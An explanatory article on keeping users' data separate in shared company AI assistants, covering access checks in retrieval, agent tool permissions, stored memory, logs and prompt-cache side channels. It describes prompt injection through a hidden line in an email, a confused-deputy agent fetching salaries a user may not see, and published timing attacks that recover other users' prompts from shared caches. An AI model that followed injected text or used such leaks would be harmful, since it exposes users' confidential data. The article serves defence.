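# Securing a shared AI system in a company: separating users' data and designing guardrails

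## How a company shares one AI model and where data can cross between users

A shared AI model is one model, or one assistant built on it, that serves several people, departments, customers or services. Many company assistants are shared in this way. When an employee types a question into a chat window or an email program, software around the model looks up material in the company's files, and the model writes a reply. The same model also answers employees in other departments. In its architecture guide, Microsoft calls 365 Copilot, its assistant in Word, PowerPoint and other office programs, "a shared service".

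Sharing one AI model saves a company from running a separate system for every team, but it also means that text meant for different readers passes through the same components. A mistake in any of them can cause a cross-user leak, in which one user sees information that only another user had permission to see. A tenant is a group of users, such as a customer or a department, whose data must stay separate from other groups' data. Separating tenants does not control what each user within a tenant can see. Microsoft treats a whole organisation as a single tenant, and Copilot limits each lookup to the files the signed-in user has permission to see.

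### An example company

In an example company, Alice works in HR, Bob works in sales and Carol is the finance chief. Dan is an outside supplier who exchanges emails with all of them. The example also involves four documents.

| Document | Alice (HR) | Bob (sales) | Carol (finance chief) | Dan (supplier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook | may read | may read | may read | no |
| Salary table | may read | no | may read | no |
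| Price list | no | may read | may read | no |
| Acquisition memo | no | no | may read | no |

Each row is an access control list (ACL), which records the people or groups who may read a document. When one person opens one file, the check is a simple lookup, but an assistant's output often has more than one reader. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper from Microsoft, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter rule that the system may use a piece of content only if its ACL allows everyone who takes part in the interaction or receives its output to read it. Adding a participant can therefore only shrink the set of usable documents or leave it unchanged. For example, the assistant can use the handbook and the price list for Bob alone, only the handbook for Bob and Alice together, and nothing for Bob and Dan together.

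### The path of one question

Dan emails Bob to ask how much the company expects to order next year, and Bob asks the assistant to draft a reply. Suppose the acquisition memo describes a plan to buy a rival, which would double the orders. The memo is then the company's most useful document for answering Dan's question, but neither he nor Bob is allowed to read it.

Bob has already signed in through the service that all staff share, which ties the request to his identity. If the software confuses two sessions, it treats Bob as Alice, and every later check correctly applies Alice's permissions to the wrong person. The application can also use Bob's identity only to confirm that he is an employee, then do everything else under a service account, a login that belongs to software rather than a person and often has wide access.

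The request next reaches a gateway, if the company has one. A gateway is an AI firewall if it carries all traffic to and from the model and runs guardrails. Guardrails are checks outside the main model that inspect inputs, outputs or actions and can block, change or flag them. Everyone's questions and answers pass through the gateway, so a fault that matches a response to the wrong request can send Alice's answer to Bob.

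Next, in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a document store for relevant passages and adds them to the text that the model will receive. In the email assistant that Bhatt and colleagues describe, software first converts every stored item into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's request in the same way, together with the email being answered, and fetches the k items whose vectors are closest. Dan's words therefore affect what the assistant retrieves from files that Dan cannot open. In an invented example, the closeness scores are 0.91 for the memo, 0.84 for the price list, 0.40 for the handbook and 0.35 for the salary table. With k set to 3, an unfiltered search returns the first three. A filter on Bob's permissions removes the memo, while a filter on both Bob's and Dan's permissions removes everything.

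A document can be close in meaning to a user's query even if the user has no permission to read it. Attackers in multi-tenant systems may be able to infer facts about other customers' documents even with authentication in place, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, a report on the 2026 list from the software security organisation OWASP.

The application now assembles the context, which is all the text the model gets for one answer: standing instructions, Bob's request, Dan's email, earlier messages and the retrieved passages. This is the last point at which the application can check document permissions, because the ACL is attached to the file and isn't copied along with passages taken from it.

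Users share the model itself, but in ordinary use it carries little information from one person to another. Answering Carol's question doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set during training), so nothing of her question remains there for Bob. There are two exceptions. The company may have trained the model further on restricted documents, whose contents can then appear in anyone's answers. The server may also keep a prompt cache, which stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recompute the beginning of a prompt it has already processed.

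Many assistants are also agents, AI systems that call tools and take actions as well as writing answers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, surrounding software called the harness turns the plan into an action, and the result goes back to the model as new input. To answer Bob's question, the agent might query the purchasing database for Dan's past orders. If the tool connects through a service account, the database applies that account's permissions and receives no information that the request came from Bob. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of this "confused deputy" problem, in which a user without access to the HR database asks for all salaries and the agent, which has access, fetches them.

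The place to stop this is in the software between the model and its tools. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) surveys the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting the two. Under this protocol, the model never connects to a data source directly; a host application intercepts each request and can require approval. Gaire and colleagues also warn that tools with too broad a reach can bring sensitive data into the context or the logs by accident.

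The draft comes back to Bob, but it is meant for Dan. Bob, who reads the price list every day, may see nothing odd if the draft quotes it. Bhatt and colleagues propose that when a person reviews the draft, the system should ask that person for explicit consent before using content the recipient isn't allowed to read. When the assistant sends mail by itself, they propose that the system leave such content out. The first option relies heavily on Bob, who is allowed to read the price list but may not have the authority to share it.

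Copies of users' data remain after a conversation ends. Copilot, for instance, keeps each exchange in the user's chat history. Security teams want fuller records. In the 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises companies to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. The advice is sound, but full logs create a second store of everything that entered the model's context, and the original files' ACLs don't protect it. An engineer who can search those logs can read what Carol asked about the acquisition.

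An assistant's stored memory carries data from earlier sessions into later ones. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, imagine a research group whose agent writes one member's preferred methods into a shared "playbook". When another member later asks what the group is doing, the agent's summary reveals the first member's unpublished work. In the example company, Carol's planning session last week could leave the note "expect doubled orders next year", and Bob's question today would match it closely. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) traces such leaks to searches over a pooled store and lists three ways to block them: separate stores, a filter on each entry's owner, or an ownership check on the search results. The fault is easy to miss in testing because, as Siu and colleagues observe, benchmarks typically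 reset the agent's context between tasks.

### Why the model cannot enforce permissions by itself

Writing into the model's instructions that Bob works in sales and must not see salaries is a poor substitute for most of this, partly because of how a model receives text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation for a widely used software library, explains that an application supplies a list of messages, each with a role, commonly "system", "user" or "assistant". A template then converts the list into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with special markers where a turn begins or ends, and the model continues that sequence.

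None of the usual message roles distinguishes Alice from Bob. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that training data for chat models normally has one user role, so developers who serve a group write the names into the text of a single user message. They conclude that models lack an explicit representation of user identity or of information restricted by permissions. OpenAI's Chat Completions interface goes slightly further, since its reference lists a name field for user messages alongside role and content. However, a developer reported in a post on the company's forum, *Dealing with multiple participants using the Responses API (message.name)*, that the newer Responses interface rejects the name field. Where the field does work, it labels the speaker but doesn't record who owns a retrieved passage or who may read it.

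Yang and colleagues sketch a format with a separate role for each user, which would plausibly help a model keep track of who wrote what. The format would not enforce that separation, because role markers are tokens too, as Bhattarai and Vu stress, and an attacker can include them in a document. An application can strip genuine markers from incoming text, but a passage that resembles an official notice still gets through. Bhattarai and Vu formalize this in a theorem: if a system separates trusted from untrusted text only by looking at the text, some input will cross that boundary with non-zero probability. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, since one success in a trillion would satisfy it, and they say it does not mean every deployment will be compromised.

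Their other argument, which is harder to rebut, is that authorisation is a property of the deployment and not of the text. Whether Bob may read the salary table depends on a record in the file system that an administrator may have changed this morning, and the model cannot infer it from the table's words. In the notation of Siu and colleagues, the model f draws its next action from f(· | p, Tr, M), where p is the user's prompt, Tr the actions and results so far, and M the stored memory. Judging whether the action is secure also requires the state of the outside systems, the set of sources that have proved their identity, and the graph of who may access what. A developer can paste the permissions into the prompt, but there they become more text, which other text can contradict. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". The check that enforces permissions therefore has to run outside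 the model, before a passage enters the context or before an action takes effect.

### Three causes of leaks

Suppose Bob sees Alice's salary on his screen. The software may have failed to apply a correct access control list (ACL) because a search had no filter, a session was mixed up or a memory entry had no owner. This is called a separation fault. It can happen without an attacker, and Bob may not notice it. Testers therefore plant canary records, which are unique invented facts, in one user's data. If one of these facts appears elsewhere, it proves a leak.

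The software may also have done exactly what the ACL allowed. In that case, someone in HR saved a copy of the salary table in a folder open to all staff, Bob asked an innocent question about pay, and the assistant found the copy. In its privacy documentation for Copilot, Microsoft promises only that the assistant shows data a user has at least permission to view, and it urges customers to set those permissions properly. Bob had permission to view the file, so this is over-sharing and not a breach of the recorded rules. The difference will hardly matter to Alice, but it determines what the engineer has to fix, because no change to the assistant's code will correct a wrong ACL.

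The third possibility is an attack. Bob might pose as Carol in the chat, or Dan might use prompt injection, which means putting instructions meant to redirect the model into text it reads for its task, such as a hidden line in an email. Attacks often work through one of the other two weaknesses. Dan's hidden line can obtain the memo only if some component makes the memo available for a reply to Dan.

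### Two kinds of control

Microsoft (2025), describing its defenses against indirect prompt injection, distinguishes measures that make an attack less likely from measures that guarantee a particular attack will fail. A deterministic control always gives the same decision for the same identity, resource and policy. For example, if the policy denies Bob access to the salary table, an ACL lookup will block him however he words the request. A probabilistic control, such as a classifier or an instruction to the model, is right only some of the time.

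The difference grows with repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt to extract the salary table independently has a 1% chance of getting past a classifier. Over a hundred attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The classifier also has a false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks or flags. At a rate of 1%, a company with 10,000 harmless requests a day would have about 100 of them blocked or flagged.

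An output filter is also limited because it doesn't have access to the recipient's permissions, as Bhatt and colleagues point out. A salary figure that Alice is allowed to see would be a leak if the same text went to Bob.

Deterministic controls enforce whatever the ACL says, including its errors. Bhattarai and Vu also concede that a user who is allowed to send email can still send something harmful. The company's systems record whether Bob may read a file, so there is little reason to leave that decision to a classifier. But they have no record of whether an email is trying to manipulate the assistant, and Microsoft calls deterministic detection of such text an open research problem. Its security guidance therefore tells designers to expect some attacks to succeed, to combine both kinds of defence, and to give agents only minimal, short-lived privileges.

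| Crossing point | How data crosses | Control that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Sessions mix, or the user's identity goes no further | Deterministic: tie every request to one verified user and pass that identity on |
| Gateway | A response goes to the wrong person | Deterministic: match each response to its request and user |
| Retrieval | The search returns passages that a participant may not read | Deterministic: check the ACL for every participant |
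| Context | Outside text redirects the model | Probabilistic detection, plus deterministic limits on what else enters |
| Model | Restricted training data or a common cache affects other users | Deterministic: limit who may use the model or the cache |
| Tools | A service account fetches what the user may not see | Deterministic: apply the user's own permissions to each call |
| Answer | A recipient may not read the sources | Deterministic check of recipients, with a probabilistic filter as backstop |
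| Logs | Staff read copied text | Deterministic: restrict access and set deletion dates |
| Stored memory | A search returns another user's entry | Deterministic: separate stores or check each entry's owner |

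## Choosing which models, servers and caches users share

A company has to decide how much equipment its tenants will share before it writes permission rules for them. If two tenants have separate models, servers, caches and logs, there are few places where data could pass between them by mistake, so separate hardware can provide some of the protection. This gets expensive because a server that runs a large model costs about the same whether or not anyone is using it.

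### Three levels of separation

At the highest level of separation, each tenant has its own model on its own server. In the example company, HR's questions would never reach a server that also handles questions from sales. Alice and Bob wouldn't share a prompt cache, so nothing could leak from her to him through it, and the company could train HR's model on HR's files without changing what sales sees. This level suits a tenant whose data would do serious harm if exposed, or a customer whose contract requires it. An HR trainee would still share Alice's server, so the trainee's permissions must be checked before the assistant opens the salary table.

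A company can also run several copies of the model on one machine. Each tenant gets its own copy, cache and document store inside a container or a virtual machine, which are software partitions of a single computer. Most application faults then affect only one tenant, but a flaw in the partitioning software or a careless administrator can expose every tenant's data. Data left on the graphics processor (GPU) by earlier work can also leak. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) mentions this as a known problem outside the scope of its study. Only separate hardware clearly rules it out. Separate copies on one machine suit departments that trust the same IT team but must keep their files apart.

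The cheapest arrangement is a single instance that everyone shares, perhaps with a small trained add-on (an adapter) for each department. Only the software's identity checks keep tenants' data apart, so one missing check can expose every tenant's data. A shared instance is a reasonable choice for users who may read mostly the same documents, and for companies that can afford to test their permission checks properly.

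### What separation costs

Suppose the example company has 12 departments. Each peaks at 10 simultaneous requests, but they peak at different times of day, so the combined peak is 60. One server handles 40 requests at once. If each department has its own server, the company needs 12, and none is ever more than a quarter busy. A shared pool needs 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 servers, which rounds up to 2. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the hardware for one instance of a large model at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. At an assumed $100,000 per server, separate servers cost $1.2 million and the shared pool costs $200,000.

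The cost of running separate copies of a model on shared machines depends mostly on memory. Suppose a server has 80 GB of GPU memory and the model's weights take up 14 GB. A pooled server has 66 GB left for 40 requests, or 1.65 GB each. A department with its own copy needs 30.5 GB: 14 GB for the weights and 16.5 GB for its 10 requests. Only two departments fit on a server, so the company needs 6 machines. If the weights took up 50 GB, two copies would not fit on one server, so giving a department its own copy would cost as much as giving it its own server.

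| Arrangement | What tenants still share | Machines in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Own model and server | Login service, network and administrators | 12 |
| Own instance on shared hardware | The above, plus the GPU and the host's software | 6 |
| One pooled instance | Everything, including the model and possibly its cache | 2 |

Most of the saving comes from using server capacity that a single department would leave idle, and the staggered peaks add less. Even if all 12 departments peaked at the same moment, the pool would need only 120 ÷ 40 = 3 machines instead of 12. A department big enough to fill its own server therefore loses little by separating.

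The pool needs a third machine as a spare. With only 2, if one goes down at the combined peak, 20 of the 60 requests have to wait, and every department may notice.

Companies can also mix the levels. If HR and finance get their own servers and the other ten departments share a pool, the pool's peak cannot exceed 60, and the company needs at most 4 machines, not counting spares. This is probably better value than either extreme for a company with one or two unusually sensitive departments.

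### A test of separate instances

Zhang and colleagues also built a system of this type and tried to break it. They set up three tenants (HR, finance, and research and development), each with its own model instance, document store and confidential files. Users log in by role or with a secret 12-word phrase. The system's "burn-after-use" feature deletes the conversation, the uploaded text and the cached intermediate results when a session ends or a timer runs out.

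In the main leakage test, each tenant's users asked for the other tenants' secrets, with questions such as "What is the salary of employees in HR?" No prompt succeeded, but the finance instance had never received HR's salary records, so no prompt could have made it reveal them. The test confirms that nobody loaded one tenant's files into another's instance. It would have been much more demanding on a pooled system, where the software can access the records.

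A prompt-only test also leaves out the underlying infrastructure, including database passwords, logs, caches and backups. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and report 55 further tests of the infrastructure. Of 35 attempts on the credentials of tenants' document databases, 2 succeeded. In the logging test, 2 of the 20 log entries visible to a tenant held leaked data. They average the results into a 92% success rate for the defence, but this figure depends heavily on the passwords and logging set-up they chose. The useful finding for another company is that both kinds of leak bypassed the model.

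Deletion did worse, with an average success rate of 76.75% over 72 runs. When the application crashed, 3 of 30 runs left files on the user's device. In a separate set of 30 runs, 4 left data on the server, partly because the application sends its deletion request only once and a network fault can lose it. The remaining 12 runs covered screen capture, where the failure rate was 50%, and faults in the deletion timer, where it was 20%. The average gives all four categories equal weight, so a handful of screen-capture runs pulls it down. Even so, Zhang and colleagues are generous in calling the combined design "a highly secure foundation". A server that deleted expired data without waiting for a message from the user's device would at least prevent the failures caused by lost requests.

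### When someone else holds the data

Many companies rent access to a model without owning a server. Keeping their users' data separate then depends on storage they don't control, and sometimes on an intermediary they barely think about. 302.ai, for example, gives customers access to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews reported that one of 302.ai's storage areas on Microsoft's Azure cloud was open to the public. It held 17.6 million files, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026).

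More than 144,000 of those files were chat logs with users' prompts, the model's replies and timestamps. Some contained home addresses and dates of birth. Over 26,000 archives held conversation summaries and attached files. Some of the logs came from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot, so the people exposed included customers who may never have heard of 302.ai. The researchers contacted the company, and the data went offline. They found no evidence that criminals had copied anything.

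The intermediary held the exposed copies, so the model makers' security made no difference. Nothing in the investigation suggests a breach at those companies. Separate instances for HR and sales would not have helped a customer whose logs all ended up in the same open storage. A company that uses an intermediary therefore has to find out what the intermediary and the model provider behind it store, for how long, and who can read it.

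There have been other cases like 302.ai. An independent researcher told 404 Media, a technology news site, that they had been able to access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app built on other companies' models. The app's developers had misconfigured its database. Model providers make such mistakes too. Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that the security firm Wiz had found a DeepSeek database containing chat histories, which was open to the internet without a password.

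A company that runs its own AI server avoids relying on an outside provider, but it can still leave the server open to outsiders by mistake. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, the network addresses at which AI services accept requests. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate. The researchers counted only exposed endpoints, so the figure doesn't show how many AI servers in general lack authentication. Still, a company that moves its model in-house for privacy and leaves the endpoint open may be worse off than it was with a competent provider.

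### How a prompt cache reveals other people's text

A prompt cache can leak a little information even when every login and permission check works. As the model processes a prompt, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token, which depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 2,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are identical, whoever sent them. The prompt cache lets the server reuse them for the second request, so the second answer starts sooner.

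Reusing a cached prefix measurably shortens the wait for an answer. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) timed a 7-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100 GPU. With a shared prefix of 2,119 tokens, the first word of the answer took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds with it. With a prefix of 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds, a smaller gap because the cache saved less work. A different model running on different software on an Apple computer showed the same pattern, so the effect comes from prefix reuse and not from a bug in one product.

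A user who gets a fast first word can therefore infer that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning, but can't see the text or who sent it. Reuse stops at the first token that differs, so prompts with different opening words share no cached work. This limit protects company assistants less, because every user's prompt begins with the same long set of standing instructions.

Suppose HR uses a form that turns an employee number into the request "Draft a dismissal letter for employee 4417". Someone in another department who knows the form's wording could find out whether HR had recently asked about employee 4417. Addagada notes that confirming this takes a single request. Recovering unknown free text is far harder on a cache that matches text in blocks of 16 tokens, because one block has about 10⁸³ possible contents. Larger blocks protect free-form conversations well but do little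 to protect filled-in forms.

### What the original attacks recovered

The best-known attack on shared prompt caches is PROMPTPEEK. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models. SGLang handled waiting requests in order of how much cached text they matched, and the attack used that order to infer other users' prompts. Later work mostly used raw delay instead. When the attacker already knew the template of another user's prompt, the attack recovered all or part of the filled-in content in 99% of cases on average. It recovered the template in 98% of cases when the attacker knew the content, and succeeded in 95% with no background knowledge. In one example, the attacker learned a person's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests.

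Song and colleagues, whose attack later papers call EarlyBird, used response times to tell with 99% accuracy whether a single token was in the cache. They also used them to recover hidden system instructions, with an average accuracy of 89% and about 111 queries for each recovered token. In another test, a document-summarising application sent all its users' files to DeepSeek under one developer account. They could tell which of 200 known documents another user had uploaded, with 89% accuracy and a false positive rate of 5%. No text leaked in that test, but a law firm's rivals might learn a good deal from knowing that it was reading a certain company's accounts.

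In *InputSnatch*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) identified the length of the matching prefix with 87.13% accuracy. Against a simulated medical assistant with a fixed template, they recovered the exact disease in 62% of cases but recovered precise symptom descriptions in only 13.5%.

These percentages can't be used to rank the attacks, as Addagada notes, because each group tried to recover something different and started with different knowledge. In Addagada's own comparison, all three attacks have a 100% success rate against an undefended server, but that figure comes from a simulation whose setup guarantees that the attacks succeed, so it is no substitute for the original results.

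Zheng and colleagues and Song and colleagues also attacked semantic caches, which store finished answers and return one whenever a new question is close enough in meaning to an old one. Zheng and colleagues inferred the meaning of other users' queries to a legal assistant in 43% to 100% of cases, depending on the area of law. Companies also face a more basic danger that doesn't involve timing. If the assistant answers Alice from the salary table and a shared semantic cache stores the answer, Bob can receive it by asking a similar question. Sharing a semantic cache across users with different permissions is therefore very hard to justify.

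### Whether a busy server hides the signal

The laboratory results assume a fairly quiet server. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) tested a live server running vLLM, another popular open-source program for serving models. Abu Bakar added artificial traffic while real users kept sending requests, and compared response times for cached and uncached text using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread.

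With no added traffic, d was 0.78. It fell to 0.21 when two programs sent requests in the background, and adding more programs made no statistically detectable difference. The cache was still saving work, but queueing delays made response times vary so much that the saving was hard to see.

A longer experiment measured AUROC, here the chance that a random uncached request takes longer than a random cached one. Guessing gives 0.5. The value was 0.650 with no added traffic, fell to 0.531 when added requests overlapped about 61% of the measurement time, and recovered to 0.574 when they overlapped nearly all of it. Repeated attempts help an attacker much less on a loaded server. Abu Bakar calculates that a majority vote over nine attempts raises the success rate from 69.5% to 89.5% with no added traffic, but only from 52.5% to 56.2% under the traffic that hindered the attack most.

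Load would be a poor defence, because a colleague with an ordinary account can wait for an evening when the system is quiet. Abu Bakar does not claim that it is one. The evidence also comes mostly from vLLM. A two-GPU vLLM system showed the same collapse, but two trials on SGLang were inconclusive.

A larger problem is that attackers may not need to measure response times. Model providers often charge less for cached text, and their interfaces report how many tokens came from the cache. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) used this count, which network delay doesn't affect, to recover eight consecutive words they had planted from a second account. They did this through one commercial relay, a service that forwards customers' requests to model providers. Each word was one of four known options, so the secret held only 16 bits, and the experiment took 258 requests. The same procedure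 with 2,048 options per word would take 98,370. At present, this method can therefore reveal whether a known text is in the cache, but long secrets are fairly safe from it.

### Comparing the remedies

The bluntest remedy is to stop reusing cached text between requests. This removes the signal but also loses the savings from caching, which Song and colleagues cite as up to 90% in cost and 85% in delay for long prompts on Claude.

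A better approach is to let each tenant reuse only its own text. A cache finds stored blocks by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from their contents. In vLLM and similar software, each block's hash also includes the hash of the block before it:

h₀ = H(block 0), and then hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, block j).

Addagada's design, KVGov, adds a secret value called a salt to the first step, so that h₀ = H(salt, block 0). The server derives the salt from the user's verified identity and a key that users never see. Every later hash builds on the first, so the whole chain differs between tenants, and Bob's request cannot match Alice's stored text even when the words are identical. The control is deterministic, and computing the salt takes about a millionth of a second. Attacks had a 0% success rate in simulation, but as Addagada says, this result follows from the design, so the case for KVGov rests on the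 cryptography rather than the simulation.

The main drawback of separate caches is lost reuse. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 request events from public chat data, each preceded by one of five long, public sets of agent instructions. The modelled cost with a fully separate cache for each customer was 2.29 to 3.14 times that of a shared cache. Most of the extra cost came from recomputing the public instructions. When they shared those instructions and separated everything after them, the cost rose by only 1.7% to 2.5%.

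Addagada reaches a similar conclusion about speed. If the first 2,000 of the 2,119 tokens are common and the last 119 are private, the first word should arrive in about 41.2 milliseconds. That keeps (149.6 − 41.2) ÷ (149.6 − 32.8), or about 93%, of the time the cache saves. The share falls to about 63% when the common part is 1,500 tokens. These figures are estimated from the earlier timings, not measured. vLLM's built-in salt option applies from the first block, so an operator would have to modify the software to apply the salt later.

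Other systems share caches by default and isolate only what looks risky. SafeKV isolates cache entries that it classifies as sensitive. According to Abu Bakar, its published results show an average defence success rate above 94% and, on one large model, a reduction in the extra delay before the first word from 50.41% to 11.74%. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes a system that monitors for suspicious reuse of one user's text by another and isolates the affected prefixes, without analysing what the prompts mean. Both controls are probabilistic, and a single request to confirm a guess about another user's text may not look suspicious.

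| Remedy | Protection between tenants | Speed or cost |
|---|---|---|
| No reuse | Removes the signal | Loses the whole benefit of the cache |
| Separate key for each tenant from the first block | Blocks all prefix matches between tenants | 2.29 to 3.14 times the cost of full sharing (modelled) |
| Common public opening, separate keys after it | Blocks matches on private text | 1.7% to 2.5% more cost (modelled); about 93% of the time saving kept (estimated) |
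| Selective sharing (SafeKV) | Depends on the detector; above 94% on average | 11.74% extra delay before the first word |

When an operator knows which text is public, the split takes fewer resources than detection and gives a firmer guarantee. Selective sharing makes more sense where many users work with the same long private documents and nobody can mark in advance who may share what. Salts don't protect a semantic cache, because two questions remain close in meaning whatever key the server attaches to them. A semantic cache therefore needs a separate index for each group of users with the same permissions.

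A company also has to choose which users share a salt. One salt per department stops Bob from learning about HR's prompts, but the HR trainee can still learn about Alice's. One salt per user stops both of them but reduces cache reuse further.

### What software and providers do by default

vLLM and SGLang both support automatic prefix reuse, and Addagada found that neither ties stored text to the user who sent it unless the operator arranges this. Hosted providers do draw a boundary, but not always where a company would want it.

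| Software or provider | Who shares a prompt cache | How to separate tenants |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, with prefix caching on | Everyone who uses the instance | Set the optional `cache_salt` field for each tenant |
| SGLang, with prefix caching on | Everyone who uses the instance | Run separate instances, or modify the cache |
| OpenAI | Everyone in one organisation account | Use separate organisation accounts, which OpenAI does not sell self-service |
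| Anthropic, direct | Everyone in one workspace, for requests that turn caching on | Create a workspace for each tenant, up to 100 |
| Anthropic through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | Everyone in one organisation account | Use separate organisation accounts |
| Google Gemini, automatic cache | No reads between customers in the valid tests by Sun and colleagues | No step indicated by those tests |

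When a company has its own OpenAI account, these rules keep outsiders out of its cache, but HR and sales still share it. Giving each department its own access key doesn't change this, because OpenAI separates caches by organisation.

A gateway can undo the separation a provider offers. Sun and colleagues tested five open-source gateways, including LiteLLM and NewAPI. All five identify customers at login, but none uses that identity to choose the credential it sends to the model provider. When two customers shared a credential, one could detect the other's cached text through every gateway, on both OpenAI and Anthropic. Some commercial relays have the same problem. On OpenRouter, a large relay, Sun and colleagues found cache reads between accounts on 12 of the 28 models they sampled, while 11 gave inconclusive results and 4 were not tested. On one OpenRouter route, these reads occurred in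 all five trials with the relay's own credentials and in none of the five trials in which each customer supplied a separate provider account.

A company whose staff all use one gateway should therefore check which account each request reaches the provider under, including after a retry or a switch to a backup model. With Anthropic, it can give HR and finance separate workspaces, each with its own credential. With OpenAI, the gateway can put a tenant-specific value in a routing field, which stopped matches between customers in all three of Sun and colleagues' trials. OpenAI documents that field as a way to group requests, not as a security boundary, so a department that needs guaranteed separation should have its own account or server.

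## Enforcing document permissions when the assistant searches company files

Separate caches and accounts keep one department's prompts away from another, but most company assistants also search a common store of files. HR, sales and finance all need answers from the handbook, while only some of them may see the salary table or the price list. Search software ranks passages by how well they match a question, and the ranking takes no account of who is asking. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the "relevance-authorization gap". They define a secure search as one that returns only the set

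{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here q is the question, u is the user, D is the collection of documents d, θ is the minimum relevance score and P is the permission policy. A separation fault is a failure to apply P, while over-sharing is a mistake in P itself.

### Retrieval faults and over-shared files

In January 2025, the British software company Sage briefly suspended Sage Copilot, an AI assistant for its accounting product. The technology news site The Register reported that a customer had asked for recent invoices and received data from other customers' accounts. Sage called the problem minor and said the assistant had shown a very small number of customers unrelated business information, but no invoices. Sage didn't give a technical cause in its statement. No sensible policy would let one customer read another's accounts, so some part of the lookup almost certainly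 failed to enforce the separation between customers.

In 2024, customers of Microsoft's Copilot discovered that it could let employees read HR documents and the chief executive's emails, according to a report cited by Bhatt and colleagues. Copilot was applying the recorded permissions, but the customers had made them too broad. Such mistakes can go unnoticed for years in an ordinary file system, because an employee would have to know that a stray copy of the salary table existed and where to find it. An assistant that searches by meaning can find that copy when an employee simply asks about salaries.

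An engineer can usually tell an over-shared file from a retrieval fault by trying to open the file directly as the affected user. If Bob can open the salary table, its ACL is wrong and the file's owner has to correct it. If he can't open it but the assistant quotes it to him anyway, the fault is in the retrieval software. This test is best done before anyone corrects the permissions, because afterwards Bob can't open an over-shared file either, and the leak looks like a retrieval fault.

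### From the file store to the context

Before anyone connects the assistant, an administrator lists the files that the whole company can open, including those behind links that work for anyone who has them, and asks the owners whether they meant to grant that access. Few companies can review every file, so it makes sense to begin with HR, finance and legal folders, and to keep unreviewed folders out of the index. Bhatt and colleagues accept that ACLs can be wrong and that somebody has to find and fix the errors. They point to Baaz, a 2010 system for finding misconfigured permissions.

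Next, the indexing software splits each file into passages, computes a vector for each passage, and stores the vector with the file's identifier, version and ACL. Each passage needs its own copy of the ACL because a search returns passages, not whole files.

When Bob asks a question, the application passes his verified identity to the search service in a signed token from the login system. The search service reads the identity from the token and adds the permission filter itself. The model may choose the search words, but it must not be able to choose whose permissions apply. The user's device is also a poor place for the filter. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, a filter in the client program stopped every leak, but only because the client ran it as intended. Anyone who tampers with the client can call the unfiltered search instead. They therefore run the search on the server, which made answers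 about three seconds slower in their set-up.

The search now produces a short list of candidates, and the service asks the original file system whether Bob may still open each one. If the file system denies access or doesn't respond, the service drops the candidate. The service adds the remaining passages to the context only after this check. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues for the same order and for keeping the decision deterministic and outside the model. Arceo and Narsing go further and treat the model as untrusted because it may repeat anything in its context.

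### Filtering before or after the similarity search

If the filter runs before the similarity search, the system takes the k best matches from the files Bob may read. If it runs afterwards, the system takes the k best matches from all files and discards the ones he may not read. Writing Dᵤ for the documents that user u may read, the results are:

before: top-k(Dᵤ)

after: top-k(D) ∩ Dᵤ

Either order keeps forbidden passages out of the context, as long as the filter finishes before the model receives any text, but the order affects how much useful material remains.

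Suppose a user may read 20% of the matches for a question, each independently of the others. If the system fetches ten results and then removes those the user may not read, two remain on average. About 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), none remain, even if the collection holds plenty that the user may read. Fetching 50 results raises the average to ten, although fewer than ten remain about 44% of the time. For a user who may read only 1% of the matches, fetching ten results leaves nothing about 90% of the time, and the system has to fetch 1,000 to leave ten on average.

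Real permissions also vary by topic. When Bob asks about pay, nearly all the closest matches come from HR files he can't open, and the handbook's paragraph on bonuses, which he can read, may rank fortieth. Filtering after the search therefore works worst on questions related to restricted material, and a user who gets an empty answer may wrongly conclude that the company has no policy on the subject.

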